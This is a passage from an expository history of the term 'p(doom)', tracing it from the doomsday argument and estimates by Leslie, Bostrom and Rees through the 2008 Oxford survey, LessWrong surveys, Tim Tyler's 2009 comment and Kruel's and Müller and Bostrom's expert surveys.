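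A second reply is that the objection has an implausible consequence. If your existence is evidence for larger populations, you should strongly prefer any theory on which the universe contains vastly more observers, even before anyone has tested it. Philosophers call this the Presumptuous Philosopher problem. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) regard it as a serious defect.

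The doomsday argument has strange consequences too. Olum imagines that a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, which would do great damage on Earth without killing everyone. People bind themselves to colonise space if the star explodes, and not otherwise, so an explosion would lead to a huge number of future humans. We would then be in the first tiny fraction of humanity, which doomsday reasoning treats as improbable. By that reasoning, making the plan protects us because it makes the explosion very unlikely. Olum thinks it simpler to conclude that the reasoning is wrong.

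Philosophers also disagree about who belongs in the reference class, the group from which you are assumed to be randomly drawn. In another of Olum's examples, a coin toss creates either ten humans or ten humans and 990 chimpanzees, and you find that you are one of the humans. If you could have been a chimpanzee, you should be nearly certain that no chimpanzees were created. If you couldn't, the chance that they were created is still one half. It seems odd for the answer to depend on whether chimpanzees can follow philosophical arguments. Brewer and his co-authors argue that the choice of class makes no real difference if the class is large enough, and they say a more formal treatment is still to come.

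The disagreement over the doomsday argument therefore differs from most disagreements about p(doom). Two people can agree completely about the dangers facing humanity and still put the probability of extinction at 1% and 91%, because only one of them treats their own existence as evidence. Neither option is comfortable, and it would be rash to base an estimate of extinction on either.

### "Doom soon" and p(doom)

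The doomsday literature put "doom" and "probability" together well before 2009. Leslie's article *The end is nigh* (1996) begins, "What are the chances of Doom Soon, the imminent extinction of humankind?" Bostrom's primer refers to the prior and posterior "probability of Doom Soon". *Apocalypse not just now*, in the London Review of Books, calls the alternatives "Doom Soon" and "Doom Delayed". A transhumanist blog used the heading *Doom soon?* (2006) for a post about Bostrom's odds. Bostrom had also debated the doomsday argument on the Extropians list in 1997, so people who discussed the future of technology online had plenty of opportunity to encounter it.

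This resemblance isn't evidence that p(doom) descends from the doomsday argument. Showing that would take something like a remark by an early user of the term that they got it from Leslie or Bostrom. "Doom" is an obvious word for the end of the world, and others had used it independently. In 1950, after four atomic scientists warned that radiation from hydrogen bombs could kill the whole human race, David Lilienthal, a former chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said he wanted "no part of the new Cult of Doom" (Time's *Cult of Doom* printed his speech). Leslie also used "doom" to mean extinction from any cause, whereas the doom in p(doom) comes from AI.

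### Leslie, Bostrom and Rees

Leslie also gave his own odds in the February 1996 article. He said that he had at first put the risk of "Doom Within Five Centuries" at about 5%, and that the doomsday argument had moved him to 40%. In his book *The End of the World*, published the following month, he was inclined to give humanity a chance of "perhaps as high as 70 per cent" of surviving the next five centuries. That puts the risk of extinction at about 30%, or about 7% per century if spread evenly.

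Going from 5% to 40% multiplies the odds by about 13. The two-hypothesis calculation would have multiplied them by 1,000 and taken Leslie to 98%, so he was applying a much weaker version, possibly because, according to Olum, he thought the argument depended on the future not being radically undetermined. Someone unsure about that should give the argument less than full weight.

Both of Leslie's figures cover all causes of extinction, and he didn't give a separate percentage for the risk from computers. His 1996 article discusses nuclear war, germ warfare, ozone loss, runaway warming, disease and accidents in particle physics before it turns to computers. Leslie considered computers a nearer threat than self-replicating nanomachines, partly because computers help to control nuclear weapons. He also noted that many AI researchers expected computers to overtake humans during the coming century,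 and that several of them thought it might be good if computers then replaced us all.

Ronald Bracewell, an electrical engineer at Stanford, reviewed Leslie's book in Times Higher Education ("Apocalypse sooner or later", 1996) and complained that after so much technical discussion Leslie merely reported what he felt inclined to say. Leslie had declined to combine the separate risks mathematically because the total can't exceed 100%. Bracewell was right that this doesn't prevent combining them. Three independent risks of 40% add up to 120%, but the chance of surviving all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, which leaves a total risk of about 78%. Finding the individual percentages is harder, because actuarial methods can't supply them for events that have never happened.

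In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom gave his subjective opinion that setting the probability of an existential disaster "lower than 25% would be misguided", and said the best estimate might be considerably higher. He attached no date to it. The 25% covers every cause, including machine intelligence, and an existential disaster need not be extinction. Quoting it as "Bostrom's p(doom) was 25%" therefore changes the cause and treats a minimum as a best guess. The 2006 blog post reported him as giving about a 50% chance that humankind would be "annihilated this century". That is compatible with a minimum of 25%, but the report is second-hand, and the claim is narrower and has a deadline.

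Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave the most misquoted figure. In *Our Final Century* (2003), he wrote that "our present civilisation on earth" had odds "no better than 50-50" of lasting until the century's end, a line quoted in Tickell's sceptical review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*. Rees was talking about civilisation, so a collapse that killed billions and left only scattered farming villages would count towards his 50%, even if the villagers' descendants later rebuilt everything.

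The book's subtitle, as Tickell's review gives it, was *The 50-50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*. The blurb on the bookseller QBD's page for the book went further, claiming Rees had said that "our species" had only a 50/50 chance. Fifteen years later, the introduction to Undark's *On Humanity's Tenuous Future* said he gave humanity a marginal chance of surviving. Yet when an interviewer for Vision's *Our Fragile Future* asked whether he was predicting the end of the world, Rees said no.

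We can't infer Rees's probability of extinction from his 50%, which was for the end of civilisation. Extinction would end civilisation, so it can't be more likely than the end of civilisation, but it could be far less likely. If one collapse in ten killed everyone, a 50% chance of collapse would mean a 5% chance of extinction. The same difficulty affects the field generally. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* notes that some studies assess extinction, others assess the collapse of civilisation, and others don't specify how bad the event would be. Rees also wasn't estimating the risk from AI. The threats on his book's cover were terror, error and environmental disaster. He told Vision that he was no expert in many of the relevant sciences. The sceptic Tim Tyler later criticised his 50-50 estimate on LessWrong.

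### The 2008 Oxford survey

In July 2008, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held a four-day conference on global catastrophic risk. It opened with the launch of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in which specialists discuss dangers ranging from supervolcanoes to nuclear terrorism. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote two of its chapters. In the one on AI, he warns readers against imagining an artificial mind as a human one, and he bases his argument on how such a mind might behave rather than on a probability estimate.

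Yudkowsky's other chapter is about why people judge such risks badly. It cites an experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned two groups of professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the coming year. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although a break with an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason. A vivid story about how the world ends can raise an estimate in the same way. Milan Ćirković's chapter describes an error that makes estimates of risk too low. Observers can't find a disaster in their planet's past that would have prevented them from evolving, so a long record of survival is less reassuring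 than it looks.

During the conference, the organisers passed round an informal questionnaire asking participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100, at up to three levels of severity. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers.

| Cause of death, before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
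|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| All causes | not asked | not asked | 19% |

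The 5% for extinction by superintelligent AI is much closer to a modern p(doom) than anything Leslie, Bostrom or Rees had published, because it specifies the cause, the outcome and the date. It is narrower than many people's p(doom), though, because it leaves out disempowerment. The 19% is the risk of extinction from all causes. The two medians may come from different people, so their ratio doesn't show that AI made up a quarter of the danger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord later gave AI a much larger role, about 10 percentage points of a total risk of one in six.

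AI is the only cause in the table with the same median probability for a billion deaths as for extinction. For engineered pandemics, the extinction figure is a fifth of the figure for a billion deaths, and for natural pandemics it is a hundredth. The respondents seem to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone, while a pandemic that deadly would probably leave survivors, although the medians don't show what any one person believed.

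The report does not give the number of people who answered. Bostrom later described them as mainly academic experts on various catastrophic risks, whose views did not necessarily represent those of experts more widely. They had all chosen to spend several days at a conference on global catastrophe, so they were not a random sample, and an expert on pandemics or nuclear weapons had no special knowledge of superintelligence.

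Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results "with a grain of salt". They had left out blank answers, though some people may have left a box empty because they thought the chance was zero. Leaving these out could raise the median considerably. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and two others leave the question blank, the median is 5%, but it should be 2% if both blanks meant zero.

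They also warned of the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind, and of unpacking bias, the tendency to give a general outcome a higher probability after seeing a list of specific ways it could happen. Anyone who answered the questions in the order of the published table had considered eight kinds of mass death before estimating the overall risk of extinction.

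## How did the term arise on LessWrong?

LessWrong opened in early 2009, within a year of the Oxford survey. It grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog where Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote about errors in human reasoning. LessWrong's members put probabilities on all kinds of things, from the existence of God to their own chances of remembering when Thomas Edison patented the light bulb, and often wrote them as P(something). The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a LessWrong comment by Tim Tyler, a sceptic who thought other people's estimates were too high.

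### Why members wrote beliefs as probabilities

Much of the site's view of probability came from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who regarded probabilities as degrees of belief. He called it the mind projection fallacy to treat a fact about your own mind as a property of the world. Yudkowsky explained the fallacy with old science-fiction pictures in which an alien monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist has assumed that any creature would find her attractive, when attractiveness depends on who is looking. In Jaynes's view, people make the same mistake when they argue about the "true" probability of an event.

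Jaynes also argued, without relying on bets, that a rational person's beliefs have to behave like probabilities. He imagined a robot that reasons about uncertain claims by giving each one a number for how plausible it is. Its judgements roughly match common sense, and if it can work out an answer in two ways, both give the same result. Building on a proof by another physicist, Richard Cox, Jaynes concluded that such a robot must follow the ordinary rules of probability. A critic can reject the first requirement, because it assumes that a single number can express how plausible a claim is. Anyone who thinks a p(doom) is meaningless would probably reject that assumption.

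Many members learned the mathematics from Yudkowsky's 2003 essay "An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem", which opens with a problem about breast cancer screening. Suppose 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of the women who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those test positive. About 950 of the other 9,900 also test positive, so only 80 of the roughly 1,030 women with positive results, or 7.8%, have cancer. According to Yudkowsky, only about 15% of doctors get this right, and most say 70–80%. Readers could see that a trained person's intuition about evidence may be wrong by a factor of ten, and that a few lines of arithmetic would have corrected it.

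In another essay, from January 2008, Yudkowsky argued that 0 and 1 are not probabilities. He converted probabilities into odds and took the logarithm, using a decibel scale that Jaynes had also used. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, or 0 decibels, while 90% is about 9.5 decibels, 99% about 20 and 99.9% about 30. Equal distances on this scale represent equal amounts of evidence, so moving from 99% to 99.9% takes about as much evidence as moving from 50% to 91%. Certainty is infinitely far away, so no finite amount of evidence can take you there or bring you back. I. J. Good had already recognised that no finite amount of evidence can bring you back from zero.

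Avoiding probabilities of 0 and 1 is sensible advice for people stating beliefs, although mathematicians use both and Yudkowsky admitted that leaving them out would mean reworking some standard theorems. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at exactly 0% is claiming that nothing they could learn would change their mind, which is probably more than they mean.

The essay *The Credence Assumption* collects some of the strongest statements of this way of thinking. Yudkowsky contrasted older statisticians, who had a box of tools for particular problems, with Bayesians, who "think in terms of laws". Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong writer, included among the core tenets of Bayesianism the idea that people can use probability to measure subjective belief and use its mathematical laws to choose between beliefs. He added, "If we want our beliefs to be correct, we must do so."

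Sotala's "must" is stronger than the mathematics supports. If someone picks A when offered A and B, but picks B when offered A, B and C, their choices look confused. The consistency theorems show that a person who avoids all such patterns acts as if they were using probabilities. As Cold Takes' *The Bayesian Mindset* points out, they don't have to write those probabilities down. A careful driver acts as if they had an estimate of the chance of a crash, but few drivers could tell you what it is. LessWrong's members did state their numbers, hoping that this would make their mistakes easier to find.

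### Calibration and the surveys

LessWrong members most wanted to find errors in their calibration. If you are well calibrated, about 70% of the things you call 70% likely turn out to be true. Members practised on trivia questions and on PredictionBook, a website where people record predictions with probabilities and later mark them right or wrong. Betting served a similar purpose, because people who have to stake money on a claim often find they are less sure than they said.

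Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who then wrote as Yvain, ran the first survey of LessWrong users and published *Survey Results* in May 2009, the month of Tyler's comment. He asked the 166 respondents for several probabilities, including that God exists, that we live in a simulation, and that doctors will one day revive an average person frozen today. He also asked how likely humanity was to reach 2100 without a disaster killing more than 90% of people. The median answer was 80% and the mean was 73.1%.

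Alexander's write-up spells these questions out in words, as "Probability of Many Worlds" or "Probability of aliens", with no P(...) labels. Two years later, the labels were in use. In the comments on *2011 Less Wrong Census Survey* (2011), the post inviting people to take the second survey, one respondent was bothered by "the P(God) type questions". Another asked whether "p(xrisk)", short for the probability of existential risk, should be "p(NOT xrisk)". Alexander was still asking for the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, but the label suggested the chance of having one. Someone who thought a catastrophe was 10% likely might have misread the question and typed 10, which would have been recorded as a 90% chance of catastrophe.

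Nobody knows how many people did this. Alexander wrote in *2011 Survey Results* (2011) that he also couldn't tell whether an answer of .01 meant 1% or .01%, and the spreadsheet had rounded everything to two decimal places. *2012 Survey Results* (2012) gives a third set of figures. The table below subtracts the answers from 100% to show the chance of a catastrophe.

| Survey | Responses | Chance that a catastrophe kills over 90% of people by 2100: median | Mean | Share naming unfriendly AI as the likeliest such catastrophe |
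|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 20% | 26.9% | not reported |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 20% | 32.4% | 16.5% |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 20% | 28.9% | 13.5% |

The median is the same in all three years, even though the number of respondents grew sevenfold. The Oxford conference gave a very similar figure, 19%, for human extinction by 2100. The LessWrong question, unlike the Oxford one, counts a disaster that kills 95% of people, so LessWrong's respondents may well have been more optimistic.

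They also weren't especially worried about AI. In both 2011 and 2012, more people chose an engineered pandemic as the most likely catastrophe than chose "Unfriendly AI", the site's term for a superintelligence whose goals conflict with ours. In 2012, environmental collapse also came ahead of AI. You can't multiply the 20% by the 13.5% to get a p(doom) for AI, because the 13.5% is the share of people who ranked AI first, and someone can rank AI second and still consider it very dangerous.

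The calibration results were mixed. In 2009, respondents were on average 27% sure that they had dated Edison's patent to within five years, and 30% of them had. In 2011, they were on average 34% sure of their date for Newton's *Principia*, and 42% were right. Some respondents in 2011 still answered 0% or 100% despite Yudkowsky's essay. Of those who said they were 100% sure, 28.6% were wrong, and 16.7% of those who put 0% were right.

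In 2012 Alexander asked what year Thomas Bayes was born and accepted any answer within twenty years of the correct date, 1701. People who were about 50% sure were right 17% of the time. Alexander called the results "atrocious". He hoped that newcomers were to blame, so he looked separately at about 210 people who had been around for at least two years and had a record of well-received comments. They did just as badly. He thought the question might have been unlucky, since Bayesian statistics feels modern and people would guess too late a date. He was probably right to be cautious. One question is a poor test of calibration, even with a thousand respondents, because it can mislead them all in the same way. Still, if members were this overconfident about a date they could have looked up, there was no obvious reason to trust their 20% estimate for the end of civilisation.

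### Doubts about made-up numbers

Yudkowsky himself raised some of the doubts in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008). He wrote that the laws of probability "are laws, not suggestions", but that applying them exactly is often too hard for humans and that some updates may be too hard even for a superintelligence. He therefore did not always recommend that people make up a probability, run it through the formulas and adopt the result as their final belief.

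Yudkowsky's example in *When Not to Use Probabilities*, the essay's title on LessWrong, was catching a ball. A fielder does better with the brain's built-in machinery than by reasoning in words about where the ball will probably land. He advised that if all you have is a gut feeling of uncertainty, you should probably stay with ways of thinking designed to work on gut feelings. *Seq Rerun When Not to Use Probabilities*, a later post for members rereading the old essays together, summarizes the rule as saying that you're probably better off relying on your evolved abilities if you have no numerical procedure for producing a probability.

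There is no numerical procedure for calculating p(doom), so it seems to be exactly the kind of number Yudkowsky was warning about in this essay. But it is doubtful that gut feelings are any better here, because humans evolved with practice at judging flying objects and none at judging superintelligence. Yudkowsky's later unease about people quoting a p(doom) fits with the essay, though he has also quoted some very high ones himself.

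Many survey respondents also had doubts. A mathematician who took part in 2011 had "no idea how to actually compute any of those probabilities" and entered the first numbers that came to mind. Another respondent thought their answers were reasonable only in the weak sense that they didn't contradict each other. A third wanted a second box for confidence in the estimate, because 10% from someone who knows all the main arguments is different from 10% from someone who has barely thought about it. Others found ways to choose a number. For a claim that seemed almost impossible, one person asked how many heads in a row from a fair coin would be equally surprising, and worked out the percentage from that. The probability of ten heads in a row is about 0.1%, and of twenty, about one in a million.

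Alexander defended the practice in a 2013 blog post, "If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics". He returned to the example of the breast cancer test and imagined a doctor who knows how accurate the test is but has forgotten how common the disease is. She could make up a figure and use it to calculate the chance that a patient who tests positive has cancer, or she could trust her intuition, which will probably tell her 80%. Alexander argued that making up a figure is better as long as it isn't wildly wrong.

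The true rate is 1%, which gives the correct answer of 7.8%. If she guesses 3%, the formula gives about 20%, and if she guesses 5%, it gives about 30%. Even the 5% guess, which is five times too high, leaves her far closer to the correct answer than the colleague who said 80%.

Alexander makes a good case for using made-up numbers when some of the others have been measured, but that case is weaker for p(doom). In his example, the doctor invents only one of the three numbers, and researchers have measured the other two. Someone estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe may have to invent all of them. They can still use the calculation to find inconsistencies in their beliefs or see which guess matters most, but it can't bring a bad guess closer to the truth as the test's known accuracy does for the doctor.

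### Tyler's comment of May 2009

In "This Failing Earth", posted in May 2009, Yudkowsky imagined comparing our planet with other possible versions of it. He pointed to North Korea and the recent economic crash, and wondered whether ours was one of the versions that fail. He suggested that AI would be the final test, writing that our Earth was "not failed until someone messes up the first AI".

Tyler, a programmer, thought it was "a bit of a down post". In his view humanity's position was "pretty sweet". He then tried to explain why so many people disagreed. The people who warn of great dangers, he noticed, often have plans to save the world. He suspected that the wish to be a hero came first and the belief in the danger followed from it. The end of the world was, he wrote, probably the most repeated wrong prediction of all time. As an example he gave the Doomsday Clock, on which atomic scientists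 show how close they think we are to catastrophe, and which he said had stood at about five minutes to midnight for over fifty years. (It hadn't. The scientists had moved it many times, and in 1991 they set it at seventeen minutes.)

Two readers objected. The first said that finding ourselves in a world that hasn't ended proves nothing, since nobody is around to notice the ones that have. Tyler answered that his evidence was how long the world had lasted. The second reader said that now, unlike then, "there are actually plausible ways it could happen". Tyler's reply to this, on 25 May, contains the earliest known use of the term. He "was wondering why p(doom) has apparently been so consistently overestimated", and suggested attention-seeking as another possible reason, writing that "doom sells". He said that people had taken notice when Martin Rees gave a probability of 0.5 in *Our Final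 Century*, and that politicians such as Al Gore were doing it too.

He didn't define p(doom) or explain the notation, and didn't need to on LessWrong. In his comment, it meant the chance of the world ending from any cause. Rees and Gore were not writing about AI, nor were the prophets and atomic scientists he had mentioned earlier.

Tyler also wrote as if p(doom) had a correct value, referring in 2010 to "the actual value of p(DOOM)". People now say "my p(doom)", treating it as a personal number, and it would be odd to say that somebody has overestimated theirs. A strict follower of Jaynes would object that p(doom) has no correct value. Tyler could reply that an estimate is too high if it is higher than the evidence supports, which makes sense on most views of probability.

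It is much harder to show that people had overestimated it. A prophet who was certain that the world would end in 1844 was wrong, but someone who gives doom a 10% chance in each decade should expect five decades to pass safely about 59% of the time, so fifty quiet years are only weak evidence against that estimate. Rees's 50%, spread evenly over the years to 2100, meant only about a 4% chance of disaster between his book and Tyler's comment, so nothing that had happened by 2009 could show that he was wrong.

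In a later thread Tyler proposed looking at better evidence, such as whether we can see the remains of earlier technological civilisations that failed and how often major mishaps have happened. Survivors can observe both, so the first reader's objection is weaker here. Another commenter in that thread pointed out that the failed prophecies still matter, because a new prediction of disaster is weaker evidence of danger if people make such predictions every day than if nobody had ever made one. That is a reason to discount the warnings, but it doesn't show how large the danger is.

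### Tyler's argument about "DOOM-based organisations"

Tyler went on using the term in 2010, usually with "DOOM" in capitals, and by then he had a particular target. This was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Yudkowsky's research group, which lived on donations and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He set out the argument most fully in December 2010, in the comments on *Best career models for doing research?*, where someone had asked for advice on how to do research that might save the world. It goes like this:

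1. The more danger people think the world is in, the more organisations they form to save it.
2. The people who form them tend to be those with the highest estimates of p(DOOM).
3. Once an organisation exists it tries to grow, as most organisations do, and wants attention, time and money.
4. Donors give in proportion to how large they think p(DOOM) is, so the organisation promotes the idea that it is large.

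Tyler concluded that such groups are likely to be "very bad sources of information" about the size of the risk. He accepted that they might still do some good, or even help save the world, depending on how competent they were and whether their fears were justified.

The second and fourth steps involve different biases. The second is a selection effect, which can occur even if everyone is sincere. Suppose a hundred people look into the question, and fifty put the risk at 1%, thirty at 5%, fifteen at 20% and five at 60%. Their average is 8%. If only the people at 20% or more care enough to join an organisation, the average inside it is 30%, nearly four times that of the whole group. The fourth step is about incentives, which could push the number up even in an organisation that had hired at random.

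The person who replied to Tyler in December conceded the first of these. They agreed that self-selection makes organisations working on existential risk "a biased source of info on P(risk)", and that people should consult other sources too. But they thought it silly of Tyler to dismiss the efforts on such grounds. They thought the field's more serious weakness was that it was probably irrelevant, because the risks are complicated and most people are unlikely to understand them or cooperate, so the work might well prove futile or unnecessary. They also doubted that anyone could reach "a good, stable probability estimate" for a question this large. That doubt, if correct, applies as much to Tyler's low estimate as to the institute's high one. Tyler disagreed about the futility. He thought people could do something about most of the risks, and recommended better systems for tracking the reputations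 of corporations, since a corporation might be the first to build intelligent machines.

Other defenders challenged the argument about incentives. In a thread under a post of September 2010, a commenter involved with the institute asked whether Tyler honestly believed that its staff couldn't earn five times as much elsewhere. Predicting the end of the world for low pay was also a strange way to gain status. Anyone who believes in a danger and tries to do something about it will have an interest in telling people, so the charge applies to every warning, including the correct ones. In another exchange, a critic of Tyler's argued that talk of doom would be a remarkably bad trick for raising money, because the budget was tiny, the story was hard to believe, and a quick, painless death in fifty years wasn't even frightening.

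Those are reasonable answers to the charge of greed, but they don't address the selection effect, which Tyler had also described in the September thread. A forecast, such as I. J. Good's better-than-even odds on an ultraintelligent machine, can come from someone who simply finds the subject interesting, but an organisation dedicated to preventing doom will rarely employ people who think doom is very unlikely. The sensible response is to give the staff's average opinion less weight and then look at their arguments, which are no better or worse for coming from them. Tyler's argument doesn't determine what estimate you will end up with, and a low estimate from somebody who dislikes the institute needs the same treatment.

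The December exchange also turned to the institute's chances of succeeding, or "p(success)". One commenter said they should first make sure that everybody meant the same thing by "success", because otherwise comparing values "would be rather pointless". The same problem would affect p(doom) for years.

### Did later users get the term from Tyler?

Tyler has said that he coined the term, "as far as anyone can tell". Wikipedia used to say that it originated "as an inside joke among AI researchers", wording that survives in Sizzltek Wiki's *P(doom)*, a copy of the article from August 2025. By late 2026 Wikipedia described it as shorthand in the rationalist community, "presumably first used" by Tyler in the 2009 comment. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* seems to combine the two accounts, tracing the term to an inside joke in rationalist spaces in the late 2000s. Wiktionary dates the term to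 about 2010.

There is little evidence that p(doom) began as an inside joke among AI researchers. If it had, there should be some trace of a researcher telling the joke before May 2009, and nobody has produced any. ABC News called the term a dark in-joke in the headline of its 2023 report, and people may well have been using it as one by then. Tyler's comment is sarcastic in places, but he was asking a real question. Wiktionary's date is a little late for that comment, though it fits the 2010 threads, where he used the term much more often.

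An earlier use could still turn up. People interested in these subjects had been arguing for years on mailing lists, in chat channels and in person, and search engines cover only some of those discussions. LessWrong's own archive is also incomplete. In the thread about research careers, one user had just discovered that a moderator had deleted a comment of theirs without telling them, though the deletions discussed there concerned an unrelated controversy.

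Later users may have taken the term from Tyler. He used it repeatedly in long arguments that many of the site's regulars read or joined, so they could easily have picked it up from him. He was also well known there, though not popular. One regular complained that he kept drawing shallow analogies between people worried about existential risk and doomsday cults, and another found it hard to tell whether he realised that readers would misinterpret him.

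However, anyone on LessWrong could have come up with p(doom) independently, because members wrote p( ) around whatever they were discussing and "doom" was already a common word for the end of the world. In the same thread about careers, a user compared "p(Crackpot | Snail Mail)" with the corresponding figure for email to decide whether researchers would take a paper letter seriously. The 2011 respondents discussed p(xrisk), P(God) and p(cryo), the chance of reviving a frozen person.

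The people closest to Tyler's comments also don't seem to have adopted his term. In December 2010, someone replied to a comment in which he had used p(DOOM) repeatedly, but wrote "P(risk)" instead. A year later, Alexander used p(xrisk) on the same site as a short label for the chance of a global catastrophe. If p(DOOM) had already caught on, one of them would probably have used it. To show that later users got the term from Tyler, you would need an early user saying so, or a series of replies in which it passes from him to other people.

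Tyler has the best claim to the first recorded use, and Wikipedia's "presumably" is about right. The people who made the term popular seem at least as likely to have reinvented it, perhaps several times, as to have borrowed it from him. If they did borrow it, they took a term that a sceptic had used for other people's exaggerations and applied it to their own sincere beliefs.

### How "doom" came to mean AI

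By the end of 2010, Tyler's own use of the term had become more closely tied to AI. He still used "doom" to mean the end of the world in general, but the organisation he accused of exaggerating it existed because of AI, and he described its donors as people hoping to prevent the end of the world "at the hands of intelligent machines". A reader who first saw p(DOOM) in those threads could easily have thought it was about AI.

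The LessWrong survey results that Alexander published in December 2011 and December 2012 still covered catastrophe from any cause, with a separate question about which cause was most likely. Members who wanted to discuss AI alone at that time usually said so. For example, Shane Legg gave his May 2011 estimate in an interview on LessWrong with "risks from AI" in its title.

The 2011 answers suggest how the meaning could narrow. One reader scored the 822 respondents who had given usable percentages on how involved they were in the community, based on their time on the site, their reading of Yudkowsky's essays and the votes on their comments. The more committed members thought a catastrophe more likely and were more likely to name unfriendly AI as the main danger, although respondents as a whole named pandemics most often. So the people who wrote most of the comments were the ones who would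 think of AI first when they read "doom", and they had less and less need to specify the cause among themselves.

That explanation is plausible, but it is a guess. Reading Yudkowsky may have made people worry about AI, or people who already worried about AI may have been the ones who stayed. The surveys are less useful for later years. According to *This LessWrong Survey had the lowest turnout since Scott's original survey*, responses peaked at 3,083 in May 2016 and then fell to about 300 in the next survey, by which time many of the original members had moved to other sites or to private conversation.

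At the end of 2012, LessWrong's standard question about the end of the world still covered asteroids and plagues. By July 2023, when ABC News explained p(doom) to its readers, the term meant the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI. A p(doom) given between those dates could refer to catastrophe from any cause or only from AI. The change was probably too gradual to date, and no published history seems to follow the term year by year between 2012 and 2021.

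## How did single guesses become surveys and step-by-step estimates?

In 2011 Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong user, began emailing researchers to ask how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. He told them that he wasn't a journalist, held no academic position and wanted to publish their answers on a community blog. He interviewed 37 experts before he stopped, probably in 2012, according to *Kruel AI Interviews*, a summary by AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that also ran much larger surveys. LessWrong's *interview series on risks from ai* lists Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, and Timothy Gowers, whose essay on extinction risk appeared in 2026.

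Alexander's surveys of LessWrong members had covered catastrophe from any cause, but Kruel asked about AI alone. Over the next decade, some people asked larger groups of experts about AI catastrophe, while others split the catastrophe into parts and estimated a probability for each.

### Kruel's interviews

Kruel usually asked for the probability of human extinction "as a result of badly done AI", and added the formula P(human extinction | badly done AI). By "badly done" he meant self-modifying AGI that nobody had proved safe. Nobody knew how to prove an AGI safe in 2011, so almost any AGI would have qualified. But in ordinary English "badly done" suggests that something has already gone wrong. One respondent complained that the phrase "pushes around the probability", because an AI that did no damage would hardly count as badly done. Kruel's revised question dropped the phrase, spelled out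 the condition in full and set a limit of 100 years.

Shane Legg answered an early version, in which "negative" consequences meant human extinction and "extremely negative" ones meant human suffering. He replied that the answer depended a lot on definitions. He thought humans would probably go extinct eventually, with technology playing some part, but he considered extinction within a year of human-level AI very different from extinction within a million years. For the one-year case he wrote, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

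Wikipedia's entry of 5–50% for Legg has other problems besides the date. The figure covers only the period just after human-level AI arrives and assumes that somebody built the AI badly. Legg also seems to have given the range to show how uncertain he was. He was more confident in ranking AI as his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second.

Most of the other experts gave much lower numbers, or none. Brandon Rohrer answered less than 1%, Peter Gacs near 1%, and Tim Finin 0.001. Pat Hayes wrote, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Pei Wang didn't think it made much sense to talk about probability here. Michael Dyer put the loss of human dominance at 100%, which would be his p(doom) if doom includes disempowerment. He thought extinction would then depend on whether "our robot masters decide to keep some of us around".

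Nils Nilsson's answers puzzled some readers. He gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do 80% of human jobs by 2050, and a 90% chance that such AI would improve itself into a superintelligence within five years. Yet he put the chance of extinction by AI this century at only 0.01%. Multiplying his first two figures gives a 45% chance of superintelligence by about 2055. The chance that superintelligence, once built, kills everyone this century then can't be more than about 0.01% / 45%, or one in 4,500. His answers are consistent only if he was very confident that superintelligence would be harmless or easy to contain.

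The historian Richard Carrier gave an estimate very close to Hayes's zero. The LessWrong discussion *All existential risks are of such vastly low probability* quotes him as giving one version of the question a probability below 10⁻²⁰, which is about the chance of tossing 66 heads in a row. A commenter who also thought extinction unlikely called this overconfident, and it is hard to disagree, because the estimate required more certainty about the behaviour of a machine nobody had built than most people can have about anything.

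AI Impacts concluded that most of Kruel's interviewees found extinction by human-level AI implausible. Kruel chose whom to email, and only some who replied gave a number, so the interviews are better evidence of how experts understood the question than of how common each view was.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

In 2012 and 2013 the philosopher Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom gave four groups the same short questionnaire. They coined the term "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, for a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as "a typical human". They avoided "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" because they thought those terms would associate the survey with particular camps. Before eventually agreeing to answer, one expert objected that they couldn't say what a typical human was.

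Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The last column gives the mean probability for the worst outcome.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Existential catastrophe, given HLMI |
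|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Two Oxford conferences on AGI, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% | 6% |
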